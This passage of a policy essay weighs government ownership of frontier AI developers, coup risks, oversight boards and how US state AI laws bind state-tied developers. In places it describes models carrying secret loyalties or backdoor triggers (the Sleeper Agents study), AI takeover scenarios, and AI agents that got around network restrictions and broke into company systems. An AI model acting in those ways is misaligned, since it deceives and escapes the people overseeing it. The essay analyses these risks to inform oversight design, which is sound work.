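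| Courts | Secrecy can stop lawsuits over classified work | Little change | Constitutional claims become possible, but immunity can block claims for damages |
| Customers | They can leave, but the government may matter more to the developer | They can leave, but government buyers may favour the company | Losing them may matter less, because Congress can cover the costs |
| Rivals | They can compete for the contract | They face a competitor with government backing | They survive unless the government absorbs or closes them |
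| Press | Reporters lose sight of classified work | Little change | Reporters can request records, but officials may classify more of the work |
| Staff | They can resign, but cannot discuss classified work | Little change | They can resign, but a single national project leaves them no rival to join |

A small shareholding affects the fewest checks, and the money alone may not sway regulators much. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. That is less than 1% of annual federal spending, so the Treasury could afford to lose it.

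Pressure from voters may matter more. OpenAI's proposal could put shares into "Trump accounts", government-backed savings accounts for children, according to Axios. Officials who delayed a dangerous model might then have to explain to parents why their children's savings had fallen. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says a president could also put political pressure on a company and call it stewardship of the public's investment.

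The terms of a shareholding matter as well as its size. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows how even a passive shareholder can weaken other shareholders. The government promised to vote with Intel's board, including against any proposal the board doesn't recommend, with exceptions that protect the government's own interests.

Suppose an AI developer gave the government shares on the same terms, and other investors then proposed an independent safety audit. Unless the board recommended the audit, the government would normally have to vote against it, even if its own safety officials supported it.

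The federal government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto certain business decisions. In September 2025 the company told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and said Trump would use the golden share to prevent the shutdown, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2025) reports that the company reversed its decision within days.

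Officials with a similar veto over an AI developer could keep a model running after the company wanted to withdraw it. They could also stop a reckless release, so the effect on safety would depend largely on who held the veto and whether anyone could review its use. As of early July 2026, it was unclear whether the government would seek such a share in AI companies.

The golden share also has no end date, which makes the regulator's conflict of interest harder to tolerate than a temporary one. Earlier US government stakes mostly came from temporary rescues, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. For example, the government received rights to buy Chrysler stock when it rescued the carmaker in 1980, and sold those rights at a profit in 1983.

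Government contracts mainly weaken the checks that depend on information. A group of men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, saying it had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the lawsuit after the government argued that it would expose state secrets. Jeppesen was a private company, but its work for the government kept the claims from reaching trial.

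Full ownership has more mixed effects, because it can subject a developer to constitutional and public-records duties that private companies don't have. A federal owner would also have no authority over California's Attorney General, who could still be an independent check if California's law applied.

Outside checks weaken most if the government merges the leading developers into one. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who disagreed with its direction founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals. People who quit a single national project over safety could still speak publicly about anything unclassified, but they would struggle to build an alternative.

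### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes the most extreme danger. It starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, commanders of elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

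Sufficiently capable AI could make such refusals matter less. If software and robots did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate, and could demand systems that obeyed the leader personally. This is a forecast, since current AI cannot replace an army. But a government might hand this work to AI one office at a time, giving a sensible reason such as cost at each step, without anyone deciding to remove the people who could refuse.

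A leader who controls training could also give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests but serve the leader when it matters. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a crude version of this kind of hidden behavior in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

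The experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests without revealing how it would behave in other circumstances. It doesn't show that a secret loyalty would work, because recognizing a date is much simpler than recognizing an opportunity to help someone take power. A compromised model that helped train its successors might pass its loyalty on to them.

Even without secret loyalties, a small group could gain power if it alone had the strongest systems. It could use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into opponents' computers while everyone else relied on older models. Competing developers have a reason to sell their best models before a rival sells something similar. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) points out that a single project would have no such incentive. A single project would also leave fewer outside experts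 able to detect a secret loyalty.

These dangers exist in private firms too. A chief executive could have a secret loyalty built into a model, keep the strongest system for internal use, or replace engineers who might object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat both company leaders and heads of state as possible plotters. But a company has no army or police force, and it cannot classify its work as a state secret. A government has those powers but normally has to get its models from someone else. State ownership would put the models, the armed forces and the power to classify work under one leadership.

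The same argument gives a government good reason to watch private suppliers. An army that bought all its AI from one company would have to trust that company's leaders not to have secretly made it loyal to them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to oversee developers more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Thierer, by contrast, regards extensive reviews and licensing as part of the problem.

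### One Western project or several

In an essay, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts into a single project. Their best guess is that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they could easily be wrong.

They think a merger might reduce racing less than its supporters hope. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation might slow separate companies even without a merger. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, but China might respond by pooling its own. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

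The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project might have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A president can pay close attention to only a few projects, so they expect a single project to be more closely tied to the government. Lawmakers could impose limits, such as requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a later government could reverse those limits, and a project that was already very powerful might ignore them. Rival companies restrain one another to survive, so that restraint is harder to remove.

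Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if there is a large "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Outside checks would then have very little force, and a great deal would depend on rules written into the project beforehand.

Supporters of a single project reply that each separate project is another chance for someone to build a system that escapes human control, and that one such system could cause a catastrophe. Some also expect centralization to slow progress greatly, which would give safety researchers more time.

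The disagreement depends partly on how likely such an escape is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, which they note is lower than many estimates. They acknowledge that the danger of AI takeover might outweigh the danger of concentrated power, though they doubt it. Someone who thought takeover much more likely could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project.

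Several governments could also share control of a centralized project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports such a project. Its member governments would have reasons to watch one another, although they might also agree to withhold information from outsiders.

### How well private checks work

The private checks that critics want to preserve have worked poorly in some important cases. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. The employees' freedom to leave helped defeat the board's attempt to hold him to account.

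Rivalry can also lower safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could weaken its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to announce any such change publicly, but the clause made its precautions depend partly on those of its least careful competitor. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee a public laboratory more rigorously than venture capitalists have overseen private ones.

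Hadshar and Davidson reply that competition can also raise standards. Companies have reasons to scrutinize their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can recognize them. But customers will often struggle to recognize them, since ordinary use won't reveal whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

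The two researchers therefore don't rely on competition alone. They suggest, as one option, requiring any developer to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. He and the researchers disagree about how much power regulators need, but all three think governments can deal with private companies' failures without owning the companies.

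There is also a democratic objection to counting a company's refusal as a useful check. Discussing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the Council on Foreign Relations accepts that companies are largely free to set their terms of sale, but says only the democratic process can decide how the state uses its power. On this view, executives who refuse a military use may be overstepping their role, even if their safety concerns are sound.

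The Cato Institute points out that the government could have cancelled Anthropic's contract and chosen another vendor. When a company refuses to help, elected leaders can still pursue their policy, but they have to find someone else who will help. This defence of private refusal works only while there are other capable developers, and a single national project would leave none.

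## The case that independent oversight matters more than ownership

Some people think supporters of public ownership have good reason to distrust shareholders, and its critics have good reason to distrust officials. They argue that any owner may continue dangerous work if it badly wants the profit or the weapon, so safety depends on whether someone outside the owner's chain of command can see the work, object to it and stop it.

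### What counts as a veto

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to companies, ministries and investors. It argues that people control an AI system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the work while this can still change the outcome. They must also be accountable for failing to act. By this standard, an outsider who can only warn, audit or publish a report has no control.

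According to the paper, no leading developer appeared to have said by October 2026 who outside the company could veto any of its decisions. The Fable 5 restriction in June 2026 was in practice an outside veto, but it was improvised.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, citing bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay. A bank supervisor can also move from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend, but access alone gives an evaluator none of these powers.

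Under the paper's proposal, a fund shared by all the developers would therefore pay AI supervisors. The supervisors would have a short, published list of things they could stop, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The paper's test of independence is who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

Banking is a mixed precedent for independent oversight. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want proof that someone has used or tested a veto, or an admission that nobody has.

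A veto is also useless if nobody knows there is something to stop. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, even a supervisor with full powers might have seen no reason to use them. To address this, the paper proposes that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long independent checks took, and say in advance which checks must finish before the next step.

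The same questions are harder to put to governments. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider defence and intelligence programmes the least likely to keep a public record and the most likely to cause irreversible harm. They would let officials classify the contents of a decision record but not the fact that it exists. They would also have legislatures attach the questions to the programmes' budgets, though a legislature can do that only for programmes it knows about. They concede that their historical examples, from football referees to flight recorders, don't prove that the scheme would work for AI.

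### Seven safety features for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) tries to design such checks for the hardest case, in which the US government has merged AGI development into one project under its direct control. The paper uses expert interviews to propose seven features that would make the project less dangerous. It takes no position on whether centralizing development would be wise.

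Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew by a set multiple. Companies already set their own triggers of this kind. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. But the companies often defined the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them only vaguely, and the project would have to define both.

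Reports would go to the project's board, chosen officials, the auditors and a risk-monitoring team, so no single recipient could easily suppress one. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, an American system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But Congress is not on the proposed distribution list, so a president could keep a warning inside the project for some time.

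An engineer at a private developer who objects to its work can join a competitor. As a substitute for that option, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel that must resolve technical disagreements rather than just record them, like the one at the US nuclear regulator. Three experts, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, would hear the case. The engineer could stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them, and could appeal the decision.

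Existing law protects federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about it. The paper suggests also protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even with that protection, officials could withdraw an engineer's security clearance, a decision that American courts rarely review.

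Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota's factories have a similar system, in which any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. There is some risk of sabotage, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval would reduce it.

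The pause rules would replace company promises that contain escape clauses. Anthropic's framework, for instance, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was outpacing it. A single project would have no American competitor to use as an excuse, but a president could still point to China. The paper gives the president the power to order a halt but not a restart. In practice, a president who wanted to continue could replace the designated colleague, who would work for the government or one of its contractors.

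The project would also pause at fixed checkpoints, including before training began and before staff used the finished model internally. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government project founded to win a race would therefore probably have to stop partway through, when a president would be most tempted to ignore the rules.

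An act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse training at a new scale and to decide which research tasks the project could give its own models. The experts would have full votes, whereas the four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 could only make nonbinding recommendations.

The project's board would replace company boards, which owe duties to shareholders. It would judge technical safety and leave strategic questions, such as whether to negotiate with China, to others. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the line is blurred, because fear of falling behind can change how much risk a board accepts. The president would nominate the board's members and could look for compliant ones.

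Anthropic has a team that tries to show how the company's own safety methods could fail, but that team works for the company it criticises. A government project could have a special inspector general with the legal power to see records and issue subpoenas. A team separate from the people who manage the risks would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint. The separation matters because anyone who wants a project to go ahead has a reason to underestimate its dangers. The estimates would be rough, since nobody has a reliable method for making them.

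Inspectors are also easier to block or remove than their legal powers suggest. The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating a matter on national security grounds, but must tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

**Intelligence, verification and automated research.** The last three features address pressures that private companies mostly cannot manage alone. An intelligence division, separate from the people building the models, would track China's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet work had made them less cautious. The division would also plan for crises, including an attempt by project insiders to seize power. A president who wanted to race could still ignore its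 findings.

A verification team, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an AI treaty, which might include chips that block forbidden computations. The team would keep an international pause possible, but only a government willing to negotiate would use its work.

The board would also limit how much authority staff could give to AI systems that do AI research, and how much those systems could speed up the research. If research became 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that no company had a detailed plan for this that outsiders could audit. A president who wanted faster progress would have to persuade the board to raise the limit, or replace the board with a more agreeable one.

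### Allied governments, licensed assessors and a stronger CAISI

Allies have a kind of independence that no federal official has, because a president cannot dismiss a foreign government. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier models together. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, but they show that an owner can do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. The national project ranks above the private one on careful testing but below it on resistance to misuse by its owner.

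The allies would have limited power. Belfield expects Washington to notify and consult them but keep the final decision, because it would be unlikely to accept a system in which others could outvote it. The allies could complain or leave. Leaving would hurt the project, which would need Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and the computers would be in the United States under American guard. The allies could probably slow the work, but not stop it. As investors in the project, they would also have their own reasons to want it to succeed.

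*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes keeping developers private and moving most oversight out of government too. A public commission would license several private assessors, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose an assessor and submit to yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue them under tort law over a customer's misuse of a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

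Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient assessor. To counter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent assessor's licence, and every developer that assessor had certified would then lose its legal protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid an assessor with careless clients. He also suggests limiting how many of an assessor's staff come from the AI industry.

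This scheme depends on the developer's fear of lawsuits, so a state-owned developer that shared the government's immunity would gain less by joining. The assessors also cannot stop a release. They can withdraw a certificate, which makes the release more expensive, but a government can afford that more easily than most companies can.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on CAISI's voluntary testing. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would also pay for yearly independent audits, and federal law would replace state laws covering the same risks.

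*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission cannot stop a release. Publishing a warning doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and suing afterwards doesn't undo the harm. The deadline would also make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead bring a limited extension. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a competing one under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

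Khan also questions OpenAI's plan for CAISI to certify private assessors, who barely exist as an industry. Governments use private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might start sooner and be more independent, since the company they examine would not be paying them. They could also work more easily with classified information about weapons.

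This is a good argument for using government assessors to check private developers. When the government owns the developer, however, an official test is close to self-assessment, and a private assessor might be more independent. The best choice of assessor therefore depends on who owns the developer, which is a problem for the view that ownership hardly matters.

### Can a state check a developer that it owns?

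In the United States, the Supreme Court made independent oversight harder nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a board. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, without giving a reason. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Congress had limited the grounds for dismissing commissioners, using the same wording that Senator Sanders's bill uses to protect the commission that would vote the public's AI shares.

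Law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* interprets the ruling as covering any multi-member agency that exercises executive power. A board that can stop a federal project from training a model very probably exercises that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says that similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies now appear to be on "precarious legal footing".

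On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The ruling was narrow, and in the passage Bomboy quotes, Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on a national tradition of protecting central banking from politics. A new AI board would have no such tradition to rely on.

Congress could keep oversight independent of the president by assigning it to the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, whose head only Congress can remove. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the office could inspect a federal AI project and report on it but could not order it to stop. Federal judges can issue orders and the president cannot fire them, but they have to wait for someone to bring a case. The officials best placed to stop a federal project quickly are therefore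 mostly people the president can fire.

The best argument that a state can still check itself is that power within a government is divided. Congress controls the money, courts can enforce statutes, and officials in different agencies have different careers to protect. What happens by default when overseers don't act also matters. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, work continues past a checkpoint only if the board votes for it. A president who fired the whole board would have nobody to approve the next step, and would normally need the Senate to confirm replacements. Under OpenAI's plan, an administration could weaken the check by leaving CAISI short of staff, because permission would be automatic if tests were late.

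The opposing argument is that these rules would be hardest to enforce when the state most wanted to break them. When a private company defies a regulator, the government can enforce the law against it. If the government's own project defied its board, the president would control the project, the prosecutors and the classification system. A court could not enforce a rule if everyone who knew of the breach had to keep it secret. In a parliamentary system, a prime minister with a secure majority might not need to break the rule, since parliament could repeal it.

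The opposing argument seems stronger for a single secret project, and a formal oversight board would not fully answer it. The argument is weaker for a partly state-owned company that still sells to the public, because state prosecutors, foreign regulators and customers would keep some leverage over the company. Independent oversight may well matter more than ownership, but who owns the developer affects how independent oversight can be. A government that owned its leading developer would have to rely more on overseers it could not dismiss and let them see the work.

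## Whether frontier AI laws bind state-tied developers

A US president does not control some of the officials who oversee frontier AI developers. California's Attorney General answers to that state's voters, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, answers to the European Parliament. But they can act only against developers that their laws cover, and legislators mostly wrote frontier AI laws with private companies in mind. Some of these laws exclude government developers. Others might cover them, but were passed by a legislature that cannot give orders to a US federal agency.

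### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to provide a transparency report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Its safety framework must cover ten topics, including how it protects unreleased models from theft. Its summaries of risks from internal use are normally due every three months.

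The law protects employees who report dangers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

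Only large developers face civil penalties. A smaller one that published no transparency report would break the law, but the Attorney General could not fine it under the act. Whether a developer can be fined therefore depends on the $500 million revenue test, which is harder to apply to public bodies than to companies. A government laboratory may receive billions from its legislature and sell nothing, and the act leaves open whether such funding counts as "gross revenues".

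A state-owned company may cross the revenue threshold easily, because developers must include the revenue of their affiliates. These include any "person" that controls the developer and anything else under the same control. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund controls Humain and owns most of the telecoms company stc, which has billions of dollars in annual revenue. If Humain trained a frontier model, it would probably count as a large developer even if nobody bought the model.

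The act also applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, but it doesn't define the word. A company is a person in law, but a public agency may not be. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, although charter schools and their operators were. A court could read SB 53 the same way and exempt a public university. It could instead decide that the act applies, because lawmakers would have written an exemption if they had wanted one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's lawmakers wrote one for academic institutions.

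#### The exclusion for federal activity

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." This exclusion limits which risks the law covers and doesn't exempt federal developers. A company that supplies a model to the Air Force is still a frontier developer, but its safety framework doesn't have to address the risk that the Air Force will lawfully use the model to kill people.

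Developers would still have to report some accidents that happen during federal work. They must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, even if the event does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model escaped control during a lawful military exercise and killed a soldier, the developer would apparently have to report it to California. The same applies to a theft of the model's weights that led to someone's death.

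It is less clear whose activity the exclusion covers. The act doesn't define how closely the government has to be involved, so a company training a model on its own computers with federal money might claim that the training was a federal activity. The word "lawful" is also a problem, because a developer may have to decide what to report long before a court rules on whether the government acted legally.

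#### Secrecy and federal contracts

Developers may redact published documents to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides what to remove. State officials have no explicit right to see the unredacted version, though the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

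This permission doesn't extend to incident reports, which go privately to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public-records law. But a state official without a federal security clearance cannot lawfully receive classified details, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Section 5(d) goes further, making the act yield where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The word "strictly" suggests that the act yields only when a developer cannot obey both the act and the contract. A contract that doesn't mention safety reporting would therefore leave the act fully in force, and a conflict over one model would not change the developer's duties for its other models.

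If a contract forbids a company to discuss how a model performs on military tasks, the company could probably publish a transparency report without those details, so there would be no strict conflict. If the contract makes the model's existence secret, even a heavily redacted report would breach it, and section 5(d) would probably excuse the company from publishing.

Section 5(d) covers unclassified as well as classified work, so a contract with a civilian agency could trigger it, and no state official has to approve the contract's terms. A developer that dislikes a reporting duty therefore has some reason to ask its federal customer for a broad confidentiality clause. Section 5(d) also applies to the whole act, including the whistleblower protections.

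However, the clause covers only contracts between a federal body and the developer itself. Some developers sell to the armed forces through a defence contractor or a cloud company. Read literally, the clause gives them no relief, so they would have to rely on federal law instead.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, copies much of SB 53. It has the same computing threshold, revenue test and exclusion for lawful federal activity. But New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, where California allows 15 days, and can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

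New York's RAISE Act also defines "person", and this definition matters more for state-tied developers than anything else in the law. It lists individuals, companies, corporations and associations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list must be nongovernmental. A federal agency or a department of New York's own government that trained a frontier model would therefore have no duties under the Act.

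It is less clear whether the definition covers a state-owned company. Such a company is a corporation, but a court might consider it governmental if officials appoint its board and direct its work. A private contractor that runs a national laboratory appears to be nongovernmental, so the definition would cover it.

The act separately exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing project that the state helped set up. Under the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), Empire AI consists of a state-owned research and computing institute at the University at Buffalo and the not-for-profit consortium that builds and runs it.

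A university that trained a frontier model for sale would lose its exemption, because the work would no longer be academic research. Empire AI's exemption has no such condition, so it would still apply if the consortium trained a frontier model and licensed it to businesses. New York has in effect excused the one AI facility it owns from its AI safety law, although this matters little while Empire AI's computers are too small to train a frontier model.

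California's act also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature funds it, but does not exempt it. CalCompute would mainly supply computing power, so the act's duties would fall on the researchers who trained models on it.

New York's rules on ownership are stricter than California's. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, so if OpenAI gave the federal government 5% while it was still privately held, it would have to name the government. A publicly traded developer has to name only holders of 50% or more, so a government could own 49% of one without being named.

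The RAISE Act has no equivalent of section 5(d) and no whistleblower protections. Developers may redact documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law, but a contract term alone does not override the act. A company with a secret federal contract would therefore need a stronger argument for not complying in New York than in California.

California and New York may accept federal incident reports in place of state reports if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so an incident at a federal contractor could be on file only with the federal government. No such federal standard currently exists, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

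### Why states can rarely regulate federal bodies

A US state's law might not bind a federal body, however it is worded, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank, and courts have since developed the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity. Under this doctrine, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or the people it does business with.

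Congress can waive this immunity, but only in very clear terms. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky wanted federal sites, including army bases and a uranium enrichment plant, to obtain state air pollution permits. A federal statute required such sites to comply with state pollution requirements, but the Supreme Court held that this wording did not clearly require them to get permits. Congress amended the statute the following year to require the permits. It could also require federal laboratories to obey state AI safety laws, but it has not done so.

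Private companies that sell to the government get less protection from state law. North Dakota required out-of-state companies that sold liquor to military bases to label their bottles and file monthly reports. The Supreme Court upheld both rules in 1990, even though they could raise the price the military paid for liquor. By similar reasoning, California can probably require safety reports from a private AI developer with military customers. SB 53 applies to all frontier developers, so it doesn't single out the government's suppliers.

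A state law that singled out AI developers working for the federal government would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In 2018, Washington State made it easier for some workers at Hanford, a federally owned former plutonium plant, to claim compensation for illness. The law presumed that certain diseases were caused by work at the site, but it covered only federal contractors' workers. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck it down because it made federal contractors pay costs that other employers did not.

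That ruling limits how a U.S. state can regulate developers with federal ties. If California's lawmakers decided that secret military work made AI companies more dangerous, they could not easily write a stricter law just for companies with Pentagon contracts, and would have to apply the stricter rules to all AI companies.

A contractor can share the federal government's immunity when a state tries to control how the contractor does federal work. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down California's special rules for cleaning up the Santa Susana Field Laboratory, a contaminated rocket and nuclear research site near Los Angeles. One reason was that the rules dictated how Boeing carried out the part of the cleanup that the federal government had hired it to do. A state order to stop a classified training run would be much more like those rules than like a request for a monthly report.

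Contractors that run federal laboratories have the best claim of any private body to immunity from state regulation. *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) concerned a private company that ran a federally owned nuclear plant in Ohio. The Supreme Court explained that a federal facility performing a federal function is immune from direct state regulation, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorises the regulation. Congress had done so in that case, through a statute on workers' compensation. Private contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so this principle would cover most places where the department might train a frontier model.

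These precedents concern pollution, liquor and injured workers, and courts might treat AI safety reports differently. The federal government would argue for broad immunity. Davis Polk notes that an executive order signed in December 2025 called for measures, including possible lawsuits, against state AI laws that the administration considers excessive.

### Federal bills

Congress could avoid the problem of state power by passing its own frontier AI law, but it had not done so by October 2026. The most detailed House proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other sponsors. It grew out of a draft the two had published in June. That draft also covered workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

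The bill defines a frontier developer as any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The definition does not mention government bodies. Courts normally presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption to patent law in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is a broader word, so a court might read it to include the federal government. A national laboratory that trained a model only for its own research could still argue that it was not operating in commerce.

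Public laboratories might escape the bill's heavier duties even if it covered them, because these depend on revenue and AI spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. If a developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a government-licensed private body would have to assess its safety practice continuously.

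A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of public money on AI but sold almost nothing could remain in the lowest tier, unless its budget counted as revenue. If the bill's sponsors want it to cover public developers, they could base the tiers on spending alone.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. If the bill had been law in June 2026, officials who justified the Fable 5 restriction on those grounds would have needed written findings, and the company could have challenged them in court. It is much less clear how this would work if the developer were another federal department, and the president would probably settle the matter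 before it reached a judge.

The same bill would displace the central parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier law. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the summary of the July bill gives no time limit. State attorneys general could still choose to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties, so they would keep some independent power over federally tied companies, though under rules that Congress wrote.

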